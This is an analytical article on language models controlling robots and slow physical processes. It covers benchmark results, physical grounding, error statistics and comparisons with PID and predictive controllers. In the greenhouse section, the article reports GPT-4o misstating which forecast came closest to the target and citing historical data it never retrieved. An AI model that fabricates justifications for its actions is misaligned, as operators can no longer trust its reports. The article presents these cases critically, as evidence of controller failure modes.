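A single video of a robot folding a shirt is almost no evidence of reliability, because viewers don't know how many attempts came before it. The robotics company XDOF therefore repeats each of the 16 tasks in its Ember-0 test 30 times on a real two-armed robot. Six workstations working in parallel can complete all 480 attempts in a day, and people label the intermediate steps, failed grasps and collisions. According to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent two months later.

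Luck can't explain that rise. If a robot can do a task half the time, its measured success rate over 30 attempts will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so a small change on one task means little. For the average of all 16 tasks, the typical error is at most about 2.3 points, and the rise was 21.6. Some changes on individual tasks were also far too large to be chance, such as the rise from 10 to 90 percent in picking up a slice of bread with tongs. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed all 143 of their valid attempts at the T-shirt.

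The T-shirt is difficult partly because of how errors add up. The cloth changes shape with every touch, and if a corner slips out of the gripper, the robot can lose the work of several earlier steps. Such a slip is neither harmless nor final. Consider a task with ten steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time:

- If any failed step ends the attempt, the robot succeeds only 11 percent of the time.
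- If it can simply repeat a failed step, it always finishes in the end, after 12.5 tries on average.
- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it also finishes in the end, but needs about 42 tries.

GPT-6.2 Astra took an average of 10.1 seconds to produce each set of movements, down from 15 for GPT-6 Astra. At one set per try, computing would take two minutes in total if the arm repeated steps and seven if it started again. The arm has no sense of touch and cannot adjust its grip while it waits for the model, which makes slips more likely.

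A model can also fail by continuing to act after it has completed a task. In one attempt in AA-Robotics v0.1, a preview of Artificial Analysis's tests on real robot arms, a model finished building a tower, kept adjusting it and failed. Every unnecessary step is another chance to make an irreversible error. If each adjustment has a 2 percent chance of knocking the tower over, 20 adjustments will do so about a third of the time. A separate program that checks the tower and ends the attempt could remove that risk, provided it can distinguish a finished tower from an unfinished one.

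Reliability across robotics has improved quickly since September. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025 and measures the share of tasks that the best available system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in three months. But a system that just meets this standard still fails one attempt in five. That may be acceptable for sorting toys, but few factories would accept it on a production line.

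### Partial remedies and the errors they miss

The easiest errors to prevent are invalid commands. Software can set the probability of every invalid token to zero before it picks one, so that a thermostat model can answer only "on" or "off". But a valid command can still be wrong. When Toropov had GPT-6 Astra choose from ready-made movements with text descriptions, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on the simpler of two tests. When it steered from the camera images instead, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on the harder test. Jev never succeeded. A fixed format can also hide a problem, because a model that would otherwise have written "the thermometer seems to be broken" has to answer "on" or "off". It is therefore wise to include "no safe choice" among the valid answers.

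Range checks catch commands that have the right form but an absurd size. A program might reject any heating target outside 5 to 25°C, or any arm movement longer than 20 centimetres. The movement limit would block a command to move 0.72 metres instead of 0.12, but not one to move 0.17. A fixed range is also the same in every situation, though a 12-centimetre movement is fine over an empty table and harmful if a vase is in the way. Safety filters can allow for such differences.

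When a check rejects a command, the software can ask the model again and include the reason for the rejection. This works well for random errors. If one answer in a hundred is invalid and the answers are independent, two in a row will be invalid only once in 10,000 tries. But if the model has misread the image, it will probably misread it again. Each retry also takes as long as the first request, so at ten seconds per answer the machine needs a safe way to wait, such as holding still.

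Voting can catch some errors that pass every check. The software asks the model three times and uses the answer that appears at least twice. If each answer is wrong with probability *e* and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of at most

3e² − 2e³

If each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the majority of three independent answers is wrong about three times in a million, and the chance of an hour without error rises from 2.7 to 98.9 percent. But errors are often not independent. If a tenth of them come from features of the scene that mislead the model every time, voting cannot remove that tenth, and the chance of an hour without error is only about 69 percent. Voting also makes results worse on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If each answer is right 10 percent of the time, the majority is right less than 3 percent of the time.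 Using three different models helps if they make different mistakes. Either way, the cost roughly triples, and the loop has to wait for at least two of the answers. Numerical answers need extra care, because three slightly different gripper positions have no majority, and the average of a path to the left of a vase and a path to the right of it goes through the vase.

An operator can guard against changes by the provider by pinning the version, which means requesting one specific release of the model instead of the latest. This keeps the model's parameters the same, but the server's hardware and software may still change. Thinking Machines notes that a different graphics card or software version can change the results of the same calculation. An operator who runs an open model on its own computer can keep the model, hardware and software fixed, but open models are usually some months behind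 the best.

Pinning a release also only postpones the problem if the provider eventually withdraws it. The operator then has to test the new release on the actual robot before switching, with enough repeats to notice if a task has become worse even though the average improved. XDOF's six workstations can run 480 attempts in a day, so such a test is practical for a company with that equipment. A small firm with one robot working at the same pace would need about six days for 480 attempts, nearly as long as GPT-6 Sol lasted before its replacement arrived.

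## What models know about force, distance and time

A controller can give the same command every time and still miss the table when it sets down a cup. Such a controller lacks physical grounding, a dependable link to the physical system it controls. Of the five objections to language models in control loops, this one seems the hardest to overcome, because faster chips and lower prices would not fix it. But grounding has several parts, and the robot experiments of autumn 2026 show that a model can be good at one and poor at another.

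### Five parts of grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that at least some symbols have to connect to the world through the senses. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more characters, so the learner never gets from a character to a thing. A language model that has learned only from text is in much the same position. One that also learns from images can at least connect the word "cup" with pictures of cups.

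That is enough to point at a cup, but not to pick it up. To plug in a charger, a robot's controller has to get five things right:

- what the words refer to, meaning which object is the charger and which is the socket
- what this particular robot can do, such as whether the arm can reach the socket while holding the plug the right way round
- where things are, to within about a millimetre
- how things respond to force, for example when the pins hit the rim of the socket instead of the holes
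- how time passes, so that the movement still fits the scene when it begins

In SayCan, the language model handled the first of these and the value functions the second.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks knowledge. The robot may have no sense of touch, the model's answer may come too late, or the interface between model and robot may not be able to express the right movement. The most informative experiments change one of these factors and keep the rest constant.

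### Good with meaning, poor with precision

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Before each movement, Astra received three camera images, the positions of the arms and how far the previous movement had missed its target. It answered with new gripper positions, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. It was given no demonstrations or depth measurements.

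Astra completed 22.48 percent of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.34 percent. The comparison is slightly unequal because Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring.

Astra's successes are mostly in the first part of grounding. On tasks with open-ended instructions in words or pictures, it succeeded 31 percent of the time, while no trained policy reached 5 percent. It arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, against 4.7 percent for the best trained policy. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4 percent of the time and the best trained policy 20 percent. Astra failed all 50 attempts to insert tubes into a rack, while one trained policy succeeded 59 percent of the time. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra could pick out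 the tile that matched its opponent's, which is the part that requires understanding, but it never completed the task. A trained policy completed it in 90 percent of attempts.

A poor interface cannot explain the whole pattern. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 used the same interface and completed only 0.88 percent of attempts, so Astra had some ability at the task that GPT-5.5 lacked. But the interface may still have limited Astra, because it offered only movements from one gripper position to the next, which suit lifting a block much better than easing a tube into a hole. According to the study, its scores cannot separate such causes from failures of the model.

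A smaller experiment tested whether Astra could work out how its commands related to the robot's movements. The team took eight scenes in which Astra had picked up the right object and changed the setup without telling it. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, in six with the images mirrored, and in four with all the coordinate axes reversed. In one of those four, Astra wrote after a few movements that it had confused forward with back, and corrected its later commands. The permitted coordinate ranges in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have given it a hint. When the team shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 centimetres, Astra succeeded in three scenes. Astra therefore seems to get some of its knowledge of the robot from watching the effects of its own commands.

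The study's trials on real robots ended early because Astra repeatedly gave unreasonable or unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. The team kept 33 trials covering 12 tasks, and only one, a bowl-stacking trial, fully succeeded. Because these trials are a selected sample, they are weak evidence of the success rate to expect elsewhere. They show that a model can top a leaderboard of simulated tasks and still be unfit to run a real arm without safeguards.

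### How the same benchmark gave 82 percent

A month later, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported the same model's results on 12 benchmarks. Astra's scores were near-perfect on several of them, including 99.3 percent on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated household tasks with altered scenes and instructions. It scored 81.9 percent on RoboDojo.

The team changed two main conditions. First, for 34 of the 42 tasks, Astra studied ten successful demonstrations before the test and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. For the other eight tasks, the "open" group, it had only a general package based on the demonstrations for the 34. Second, the team allowed up to ten times the normal number of movement steps. The table shows the success rates in percent.

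| Task group | *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, normal steps | Cai and colleagues, normal steps | Cai and colleagues, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 28.3 | 75.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 15.0 | 87.5 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 70.0 | 96.7 |
| Open | 31.0 | 15.0 | 67.5 |
| All tasks | 22.5 | 27.6 | 81.9 |

Most of the difference between the two studies comes from the extra steps. Under the normal limit, the scores are only 5 points apart, and the second study ran 210 episodes, so its score could easily be off by 3 points by chance. The other 54 points came from letting the same episodes continue.

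The effect of the demonstrations is harder to judge. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* also tested demonstrations, but only one at a time. On 340 matched attempts, success fell from 22.9 percent to 17.9 percent with a demonstration in pictures and to 12.9 percent with one in words. A single example in the prompt may mislead the model, for instance by suggesting positions from a different scene, while ten demonstrations that it can study in advance and turn into programs may help. The two studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

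The jump in precision from 15 to 87.5 percent with extra steps suggests that Astra has a rough idea of distance, since more steps would only produce more misses if it had none and would hardly be needed if it knew distances exactly. It seems to make an estimate, see the error and correct it, which is how feedback makes up for an inaccurate controller. With the extra steps, an average episode took 3 hours 37 minutes of computing. Astra put pens into a holder in all five simulated episodes, but each took almost four and a half hours and 55 million tokens, or about $55 by the team's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens.

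### From pixels to millimetres

Astra's trouble with distance starts with the camera. A single picture shows the direction of an object much more accurately than its distance. Suppose a mug handle is 5 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away, and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels. The handle's width in the picture is

600 × 5 / 50 = 60 pixels

If the model misjudges the handle's sideways position by one pixel, the error on the table is 50/600 centimetres, or less than a millimetre. Misjudging the width by one pixel changes its distance estimate by a sixtieth of 50 centimetres, or more than 8 millimetres.

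One failure that Cai and colleagues describe fits this geometry. Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. In the head camera's image, the handle of one mug overlapped its peg, and Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging. It hadn't checked whether the peg went through the handle or was behind it, and the mug ended up on the table.

The failure arose partly because the model did not check. Missing knowledge is not the best explanation, since a second view or a gentle tug would have settled the matter. In a separate test on RoboDojo without demonstrations, Cai and colleagues added a second agent that only judged the result of each action and suggested whether to continue, adjust or retry. Success rose from 15.6 to 24.7 percent, while token use rose by only 7 percent.

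Distance may also explain why, in RoboCurve's published tests of robot models, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In many of the failed puzzle attempts, Astra gripped the piece by its knob and carried it close to the slot but could not get it in. Huxiu reports that in the same tests, Claude Fable 5.1 got the block into the bowl only 8 times.

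It is tempting to conclude that Astra understands bowls but not puzzles. A single level of accuracy could produce both results. Suppose the gripper misses its target by a typical error σ in each of two directions, and the errors follow a bell curve. The chance of ending up within a distance *r* of the target is

P = 1 − e^(−r²/(2σ²))

A steady improvement in accuracy can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. With a typical placement error of 5 millimetres, an object will almost never miss a bowl with a radius of 5 centimetres, but a puzzle piece will go into a slot that tolerates an error of 2.3 millimetres only 10 percent of the time. If the typical error falls to 2.5 millimetres, the piece goes in on about a third of attempts, and at 1 millimetre on 93 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real insertion also depends on angle and friction.

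### The plug and the socket

Once two objects touch, accurate positions are no longer enough. An arm that follows position commands behaves roughly like a spring between where it is and where its command puts it:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

If a robot arm has a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre and is commanded to a point 2 millimetres behind the face of a socket, it pushes with 40 newtons, about the weight of four litres of water. With a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, the same error produces a push of 2 newtons. A person plugging in a charger in the dark lets the pins slide lightly over the socket until they drop into the holes, which a stiff arm without a sense of touch can't do.

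In their tests on eight real robots, Cai and colleagues found rigid pick-and-place tasks reliable, with 17 successes in 18 trials. Inserting a plug failed in all 11 trials, on three different robots, for several reasons:

- On one arm, a Franka Research 3, the plug typically hit the socket at the first failed attempt, and the robot's own protection halted it.
- On another, a Franka Panda, Astra gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would allow insertion. In one trial it noticed that small pushes were producing less and less movement, backed off by 2.2 millimetres and reported the insertion as unverified.
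- On a smaller arm, the PiPER, the cameras barely showed the pins and the socket, and the arm could not easily reach a position that would have given a better view. Two of the three trials ended in a collision fault.

The 11 failures on real robots are weak evidence of a gap between simulation and reality. Astra plugged in a charger in all five simulated episodes, but there it had demonstrations and up to ten times the normal steps, and on the real robots it had neither. The fairer comparison is with *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, in which Astra had neither in simulation and failed at the same charger task 50 times out of 50. The 11 failures are better evidence that the remedy that worked in simulation is rarely practical in reality, where the first collision between plug and socket may stop the robot. A simulated plug can hit the socket a hundred times without consequences.

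Poor views and limited reach account for some of the plug failures, and the careless grip was a planning failure. Astra's documented inputs in these trials were pictures, positions and the robot's state, but not force at the plug. Astra could not distinguish a tight fit from a blocked one, so backing off when the plug stopped moving was reasonable.

On a wheeled robot with better information about its joints, Astra used joint effort as a partial substitute for touch. To press a button on a washing machine, it approached in small steps and treated a change in the effort of the arm's joints as a sign of contact. It pressed the button in both trials. So the model can apply some knowledge of how contact affects a motor when the robot supplies the reading.

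Astra's lack of knowledge was plainer with hands that had separate fingers. On a robot with two such hands, it had to write its own program for grasping a toy, and it failed in all three trials of up to an hour each. With grasp scripts written by a person, it succeeded in all three trials, taking 9 to 26 minutes. The hands, cameras and model were the same, so what Astra had lacked was knowledge of how to close these particular fingers around an object. Some finger joints also stalled under load during repeated attempts. Astra had no direct reading of that load and relied on a temperature limit it had chosen itself. The hand reached that limit, 62°C.

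### Failures that come from the interface

How a model has to express a movement can affect its success more than what it knows about the movement. On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of long household chores in simulation, Astra completed 1 percent of the tasks when it had to command the angle of every joint in the robot's arms. It completed 37 percent when it could give the position and orientation of each gripper and leave the joints to ordinary software. On RoboDojo, switching from gripper positions and orientations to joint angles lowered success from 15.6 to 9.7 percent.

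When Astra had to control a robot through joint commands, its trouble with household chores was mostly in calculating the joint angles, a problem engineers solved decades ago. A test that used only joint commands would have wrongly suggested that Astra knew almost nothing about the chores. People don't calculate joint angles consciously either, and few could say how many degrees their elbow bends when they reach for a glass.

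Camera placement has a similar effect. Astra had to put a plastic flower into a vase, with the gripper holding the stem from above. On a one-armed robot, the wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up on the table. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. The two robots differed in other ways, but the missing view explains the failure more convincingly than a lack of knowledge about flowers.

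Navigation can suffer badly when a robot does not measure its own travel. In the humanoid simulation by Artificial Analysis, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. When Cai and colleagues had Astra navigate a room on a real wheeled robot, it succeeded in only 9 of 23 trials. That robot's software estimated its position by adding up the speeds it had commanded, so errors from wheel slip were never corrected. The robot lost its heading and, in some trials, Astra did not recognise that it had already reached the goal, which has more to do with the model than with the wheels.

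Some failures in the same humanoid simulation are harder to attribute to a specific cause. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record at fitting a part onto a cart suggests that it can position a rigid object accurately after some practice, but no model completed the laundry task. Cloth has no fixed shape, so its position is hard to describe and its response to a pull is hard to predict. The task also requires a good grasp and a reach into a narrow drum, and the published results do not separate these difficulties.

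### An egg on a running clock

Most robot tests leave out the time aspect of physical grounding because the simulator pauses until the model responds. RoboDojo's normal step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per task, which Astra took an average of 55 minutes to compute.

Because the clock stops while the model computes, slow computing cannot explain failures in these tests, even when something in the scene is moving. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* describes Astra missing an object on a simulated conveyor belt in a task where the target is shown as a picture. Astra succeeded in only 4 percent of attempts at this task. In a similar task, where it had to remember an object and pick the matching one from the belt, it succeeded in 62 percent, so it can sometimes time a grasp under these conditions. The first task must be hard for another reason, perhaps because Astra has trouble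 recognising the target or because it gets no new image while the arm is moving.

To test what happens when time keeps passing while a model decides, Cai and colleagues built a simulated apartment with working appliances. Astra had to cook an egg and turn off the burner when the egg had set. It made the right decision but took 8 seconds to do so, with the burner still on. The robot turned the burner off about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred.

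Slow response is clearly part of the cause, but the 8-second decision accounts for only a small share of the 90 seconds. Later decisions and the movement itself must have taken up most of the rest. A slow cook can still make a good fried egg by turning off the heat early, but Astra waited until the egg looked finished. To turn off the heat in time, it would have needed to account for how long it takes to act and for the hot pan, which goes on cooking after the burner is off.

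Other mistakes in the apartment would have happened at any speed. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, turned to carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. At an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. Astra left the door open because it failed to keep track of its own actions. The tap mistake comes closest to a lack of physical knowledge, because Astra could have tried another direction without an extra sensor. The team chose these few episodes as examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

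Astra does better when the robot can safely stand still between movements, which gives it time to look again. In one task, a humanoid had to walk up to a table and stop about 10 centimetres from it. In one run, Astra shortened the robot's forward steps from about 12 centimetres to about 2 as it neared the table. The robot stopped without touching the table in all three trials, but Astra estimated the remaining gap at 15 to 20 centimetres, and nobody measured the actual distance.

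### Does grounding need a body's experience?

Some roboticists believe that a model can acquire the missing parts of grounding only from bodily data, meaning records of what happened when a robot moved, pushed and slipped. Their best argument is that text and images leave out physical information that training cannot recover. People describe how to change a tyre, for example, but they almost never write down how hard they pressed or how the wrench felt just before the nut gave way. Similarly, a photograph does not show whether a box is full.

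The results on contact tasks support them. Trained policies far smaller than the largest general models beat Astra at inserting tubes and building towers on RoboDojo, and they had practice with robots, which Astra lacked. Even such practice may not be enough. Huxiu describes experiments at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, in which a general robot model easily picked up a screwdriver but needed further trial-and-error training on the robot to align the tool quickly with a tiny screw.

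The opposing view is that grounding improves gradually as general models become more capable. Text and video contain much indirect evidence about the physical world, including physics textbooks, repair manuals and videos of falling objects. A model that has learned enough from this evidence may need only a little feedback to adjust to a particular robot. The strongest evidence for this view is the rise from 0.88 percent with GPT-5.5 to 22.48 percent with GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks and through the same interface. On RoboLab, a benchmark of simulated tasks, Astra had no demonstrations to study but completed 57 percent of the tasks under the normal step limit, compared with 43 percent for the best trained policy.

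Cai and colleagues also compared Astra with and without demonstrations on SIMPLE, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Under the normal step limit, demonstrations raised its successes from 65 to 77 out of 80. With up to ten times the steps, it succeeded in 79 of 80 with or without them, so on these fairly easy tasks, Astra's own attempts made up for the lack of demonstrations.

That result suggests a position between the two, in which handling contact does seem to require experience, but the model can get it outside training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Astra wrote a program that played a simulated piano with two robotic hands, and improved it through trial and error. After 33 tries and 34 minutes, the program scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", slightly better than a reference program trained by reinforcement learning. The same program then scored 0.90 on a C major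 scale, which uses only white keys, but 0.56 on a D major scale, which also needs black ones. So a model can gain this experience quickly if it has a safe place to practise, but what it learns may be narrow.

It is unclear whether Astra's training included robot data. Huxiu and many studies describe it as a general model without special robot training, but its general training data could still have included robot videos, program code and public collections of recorded movements from the web. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* points out that nobody has ruled out benchmark-related material in the training of a closed model. Playground believes that the leading companies have begun to train their models for robots, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company will build humanoid robots.

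Astra's behaviour gives only indirect clues about its training. People who steer a robot to record demonstrations usually watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a spare arm's camera around, so Astra probably did not learn its solution to the flower task by imitating such recordings. Its poor results with joint angles also suggest that it had not learned much from raw robot movements. It could still have been trained on tasks in simulation, where a model could discover both habits by itself. If OpenAI did use such training, the large improvement from GPT-5.5 to Astra would be at least as much evidence for the value of bodily data as for the value of scale.

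Models' precision is improving fast, as GPT-6.2 Astra's gains on XDOF's real-robot tasks showed. Those gains are large enough that it is hard to argue language models cannot learn fine movement. They are less informative about force, because a model can improve at many of these tasks just by placing the gripper more accurately.

A better test of force would repeat the plug task with a force reading at the wrist, an arm compliant enough that collisions do no harm, and several dozen attempts without demonstrations. If the model learned to insert the plug by touch, the 11 failures would have been due mainly to inadequate sensing and too little safe practice. If it still failed with a clear view and force readings, the case for training on bodily data would be much stronger.

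## Language models controlling slow processes

Processes that change over minutes, such as the temperature of an office, change little while a slow model responds, so they are well suited to testing the barriers other than delay. Language models have kept several such processes close to their targets. They have not yet shown a clear advantage over a well-tuned conventional controller, although most of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

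### A thermostat's rule in plain English

The simplest design gives the model a thermostat's rule in words. In late 2025, researchers tried this on a simulated oven that had to stay within 10 degrees of 150°C. They told a Llama 3 model on a desktop computer to switch the heater on below 140°C and off above 160°C, and otherwise to repeat its last command. The model could answer only 0 or 1, and the software always took the most likely token. Its commands matched those of a conventional program with the same rule, and both switched the heater 20 times. When the researchers replaced the rule with a single threshold at 150°C, the heater switched 58 times, which would wear out a real relay much sooner.

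A rule written in words can evidently be as exact as code if it contains exact numbers. But the conventional program does the same job with two comparisons. The software already included that program as a fallback for invalid answers, so the program could have run the oven without the model. Someone who can describe a rule but can't program it would do better to have a model translate the rule into code once.

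### A greenhouse in a box

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, gave a language model a real plant, in both senses. Their miniature greenhouse measures 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres and contains a living plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the temperature in the box, the temperature of the room and a target that changed over time. It set the heater's power, switched the fan on or off, and gave a short reason. The team built three kinds of controller:

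- The prompt-only version made one call to the model, with no other information.
- The database-assisted version could search records of earlier runs, including six hours under a model predictive controller. Such a controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to compare possible series of commands, applies the first command of the best series, and then repeats the calculation.
- The prediction-assisted version could propose several settings and have a separate program forecast the temperature for each. The team tried a linear formula, a neural network, and a physics equation with a neural network to correct it.

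The physics equation needed correcting because it covered only the air, but the walls and soil also absorb heat, and some heat escapes. The box holds about 180 grams of air, which 100 watts would warm by half a degree per second. The neural network, trained on recordings, forecast a rise of only about three degrees in ten minutes at full power.

The prompt-only version had no such recordings but followed the target reasonably well. Frequent readings let it correct a poor guess about how the box would respond. The version with the database and the one with the neural network had the lowest average errors, closely followed by a prompt-only version that the team had told to use the fan less. The extra tools mostly changed the style of control. With the database, GPT-4o tended to run the heater at full power or not at all. With forecasts, it used more of the intermediate power levels, and some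 of these versions oscillated near the target.

The logs contain mistakes that don't show up in the averages. In one case the box had to warm from 27 to 30°C, and GPT-4o used the neural network to forecast the results of four heater settings with the fan off. The forecasts were 26.80°C with the heater off, 28.43°C at half power, 28.93°C at 80 percent and 30.08°C at full power. GPT-4o chose 80 percent and recorded that this setting came closest to 30°C. Avoiding full power to prevent overshooting may have been sensible, but the statement about the forecasts was false, and a line of code that picks the smallest difference would have avoided the error.

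In another case, the box had to warm from 28.4 to 31°C, but the database search stopped early. GPT-4o set the heater to 75 percent and turned on the fan, which blows in room air at 22.6°C. To justify this, it cited historical data it had never retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues suggest a check that blocks any action unless the search has returned at least one record. In the greenhouse, the next reading would soon have exposed the mistake.

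### What "minimal" fan use means

The team then changed the instruction to put minimal fan use ahead of accuracy. All versions used the fan less, but the prompt-only and database-assisted versions changed little because they had already used it sparingly. The prediction-assisted versions used it noticeably less, but their errors grew whenever the target fell, because the fan is the main way to cool the box.

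Rasheed and colleagues describe this as a greater sensitivity to constraints. It is at least partly obedience, because an instruction that ranks the fan above accuracy does ask the model to leave the box too warm. The trouble is that the instruction does not say how much accuracy the operator would give up. A predictive controller needs that figure. In a companion study of the same greenhouse, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), it minimised

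cost = 10 × (temperature error)² + (fan)² + (heater)²

with the fan at 0 or 1 and the heater between 0 and 1. Running the fan for one step is worthwhile if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1, for instance by removing an error of about a third of a degree. "Minimal" contains no such exchange rate, so the model has to guess one and may guess differently a minute later. On the other hand, a grower can change the instruction without knowing what a squared error is.

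In the companion study, the predictive controller had the lowest average error. The best language-model version behaved similarly but worked the heater and fan harder. But the temperature sensor was accurate only to within half a degree, and Rasheed and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to call any controller superior. They see the language model's advantage as being easy to set up, whereas a predictive controller requires a model of the plant and some expertise in optimisation.

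That advantage is smaller than it looks. The forecasting programs needed about 53 hours of recordings, so only the prompt-only and database-assisted versions avoided modelling the box. Neither study tested a thermostat or a PID controller, the obvious first choices for a box with one heater and one fan.

The model is also expensive at this scale. One decision a minute would cost about $14.50 a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, assuming the same token counts as for the half-hourly supervisor described earlier. Running the 100-watt heater all day costs about 50 cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A commercial greenhouse with 100 kilowatts of heating would need no more decisions than the box but could spend $480 a day on heat, so a saving of about 3 percent would cover the cost of the model.

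### Two heaters against a PID controller

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), from Imperial College London, directly compares language-model agents with PID control. The controller had to hold the average temperature of two small electric heaters at a target while a fan blew on one of them. One language-model agent proposed the power for both heaters. Other agents checked whether the average would move towards the target and whether the power was within its limits, and asked for a new proposal if either check failed. The table gives the time-weighted average error in degrees.

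| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 1.29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | not tested | 2.12 |

GPT-3.5's error was 35 percent larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation, so the abstract's description of the performance as similar to PID control is generous. The task suits a PID controller very well because the fan removes heat steadily, and the integral term raises the power until the average temperature is back on target, without any information about the fan.

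Delay was again a problem, even on this slow plant. Each command was meant to run for 30 seconds, but on the real heaters the agents took 34 seconds on average to agree on one, and once took 73. Meanwhile the heaters stayed at their old setting, so the temperatures drifted from the values the agents were using. This led to more rejected proposals and even longer delays. A single call to a fast model would probably have avoided this, so much of the problem came from using a chain of agents.

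Vyas and Mercangöz also report that the models made physics errors. They sometimes gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, ignored heat losses, or tried to solve a differential equation in a single large step. In one comparison, the correct calculation showed a heater warming by 0.5 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second, but the language model predicted 3.7 degrees. Those numbers fit a heater that receives about 0.28 watts and loses about 0.23 watts to the room. The model's prediction left out this loss, although the prompt had supplied all the constants needed to calculate it.

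Current models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and can also write and run a program for such a calculation, so these errors are poor evidence of what a language model would do today. But even a better model would have to outperform a formula that needs no prediction by enough to justify the model's cost.

### Finding a way back from a fault

A PID controller can't plan how to restart a plant after a pump has failed, so fault recovery looks like a more promising use for a language model. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this use with finite state machines. A finite state machine lists the states a plant can be in, such as "filling" or "stopped", and the permitted changes between them. The model had to find a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. If a route was rejected, the model could try again up to five times.

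GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a valid route in every machine. Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, found a valid route in only 30 percent of the largest machines, which had 25 states and 300 permitted changes. It often proposed routes that the checker had already rejected. The abstract gives the number of machines as 180, but the results list 20 machines at each of ten sizes, for a total of 200.

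The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With 25 states there are 600 possible changes, so the largest machines permit half of them. A direct jump to the normal state is allowed half the time, and a route through one randomly chosen state a quarter of the time. Someone who never looked at the list could propose the direct jump and then five different one-stop routes, and would succeed with a probability of

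1 − ½ × (¾)⁵ ≈ 88%

A standard search program would do better than any of the models, finding the shortest route every time in a tiny fraction of a second, after examining at most 300 changes. GPT-4o took about four seconds on the largest machines, and its routes were on average half a step longer than necessary.

A language model could be more useful for faults that nobody has listed. If an operator reported a grinding noise from a valve, for example, the model could connect it with a passage in the maintenance manual. The experiment could not test this ability because its states were numbers with no meaning attached.

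### Seven and a half weeks in an office

The longest trials with people present have taken place in buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published up to March 2026. Fifteen were mainly about control, and 12 of those took place only in simulation. The reviewers found no sustained use in normal operation and judged none of the systems ready for industry. They also warn that the labels given to studies can be misleading. One team calls its hospital cooling project a field study, but it tested its controller in a simulation of the hospital's equipment, where the controller saved 1.9 percent more energy than an expert's rules.

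The main exception is a trial in a working office by Mitsubishi Electric, which makes air conditioners. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) gave a general model temperature and occupancy readings, earlier data, and staff comments about feeling too warm or too cold. The model acted as a supervisor, choosing the temperature setting and leaving the air conditioners' own controls to reach it. Electricity use fell by up to 47.92 percent compared with the office's baseline operation, and comfort improved by up to 26.36 percent. According to Neubauer and colleagues, the trial ran for about seven and a half weeks in two periods, with people in the loop.

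The saving of nearly half is the best result rather than the average, and it depends on how wasteful the baseline was. An office that cools empty rooms can save a great deal with a timer. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in a different office where predictive control cut heating and cooling energy by 40 percent. The two figures don't show which method is better, because the buildings and baselines differ.

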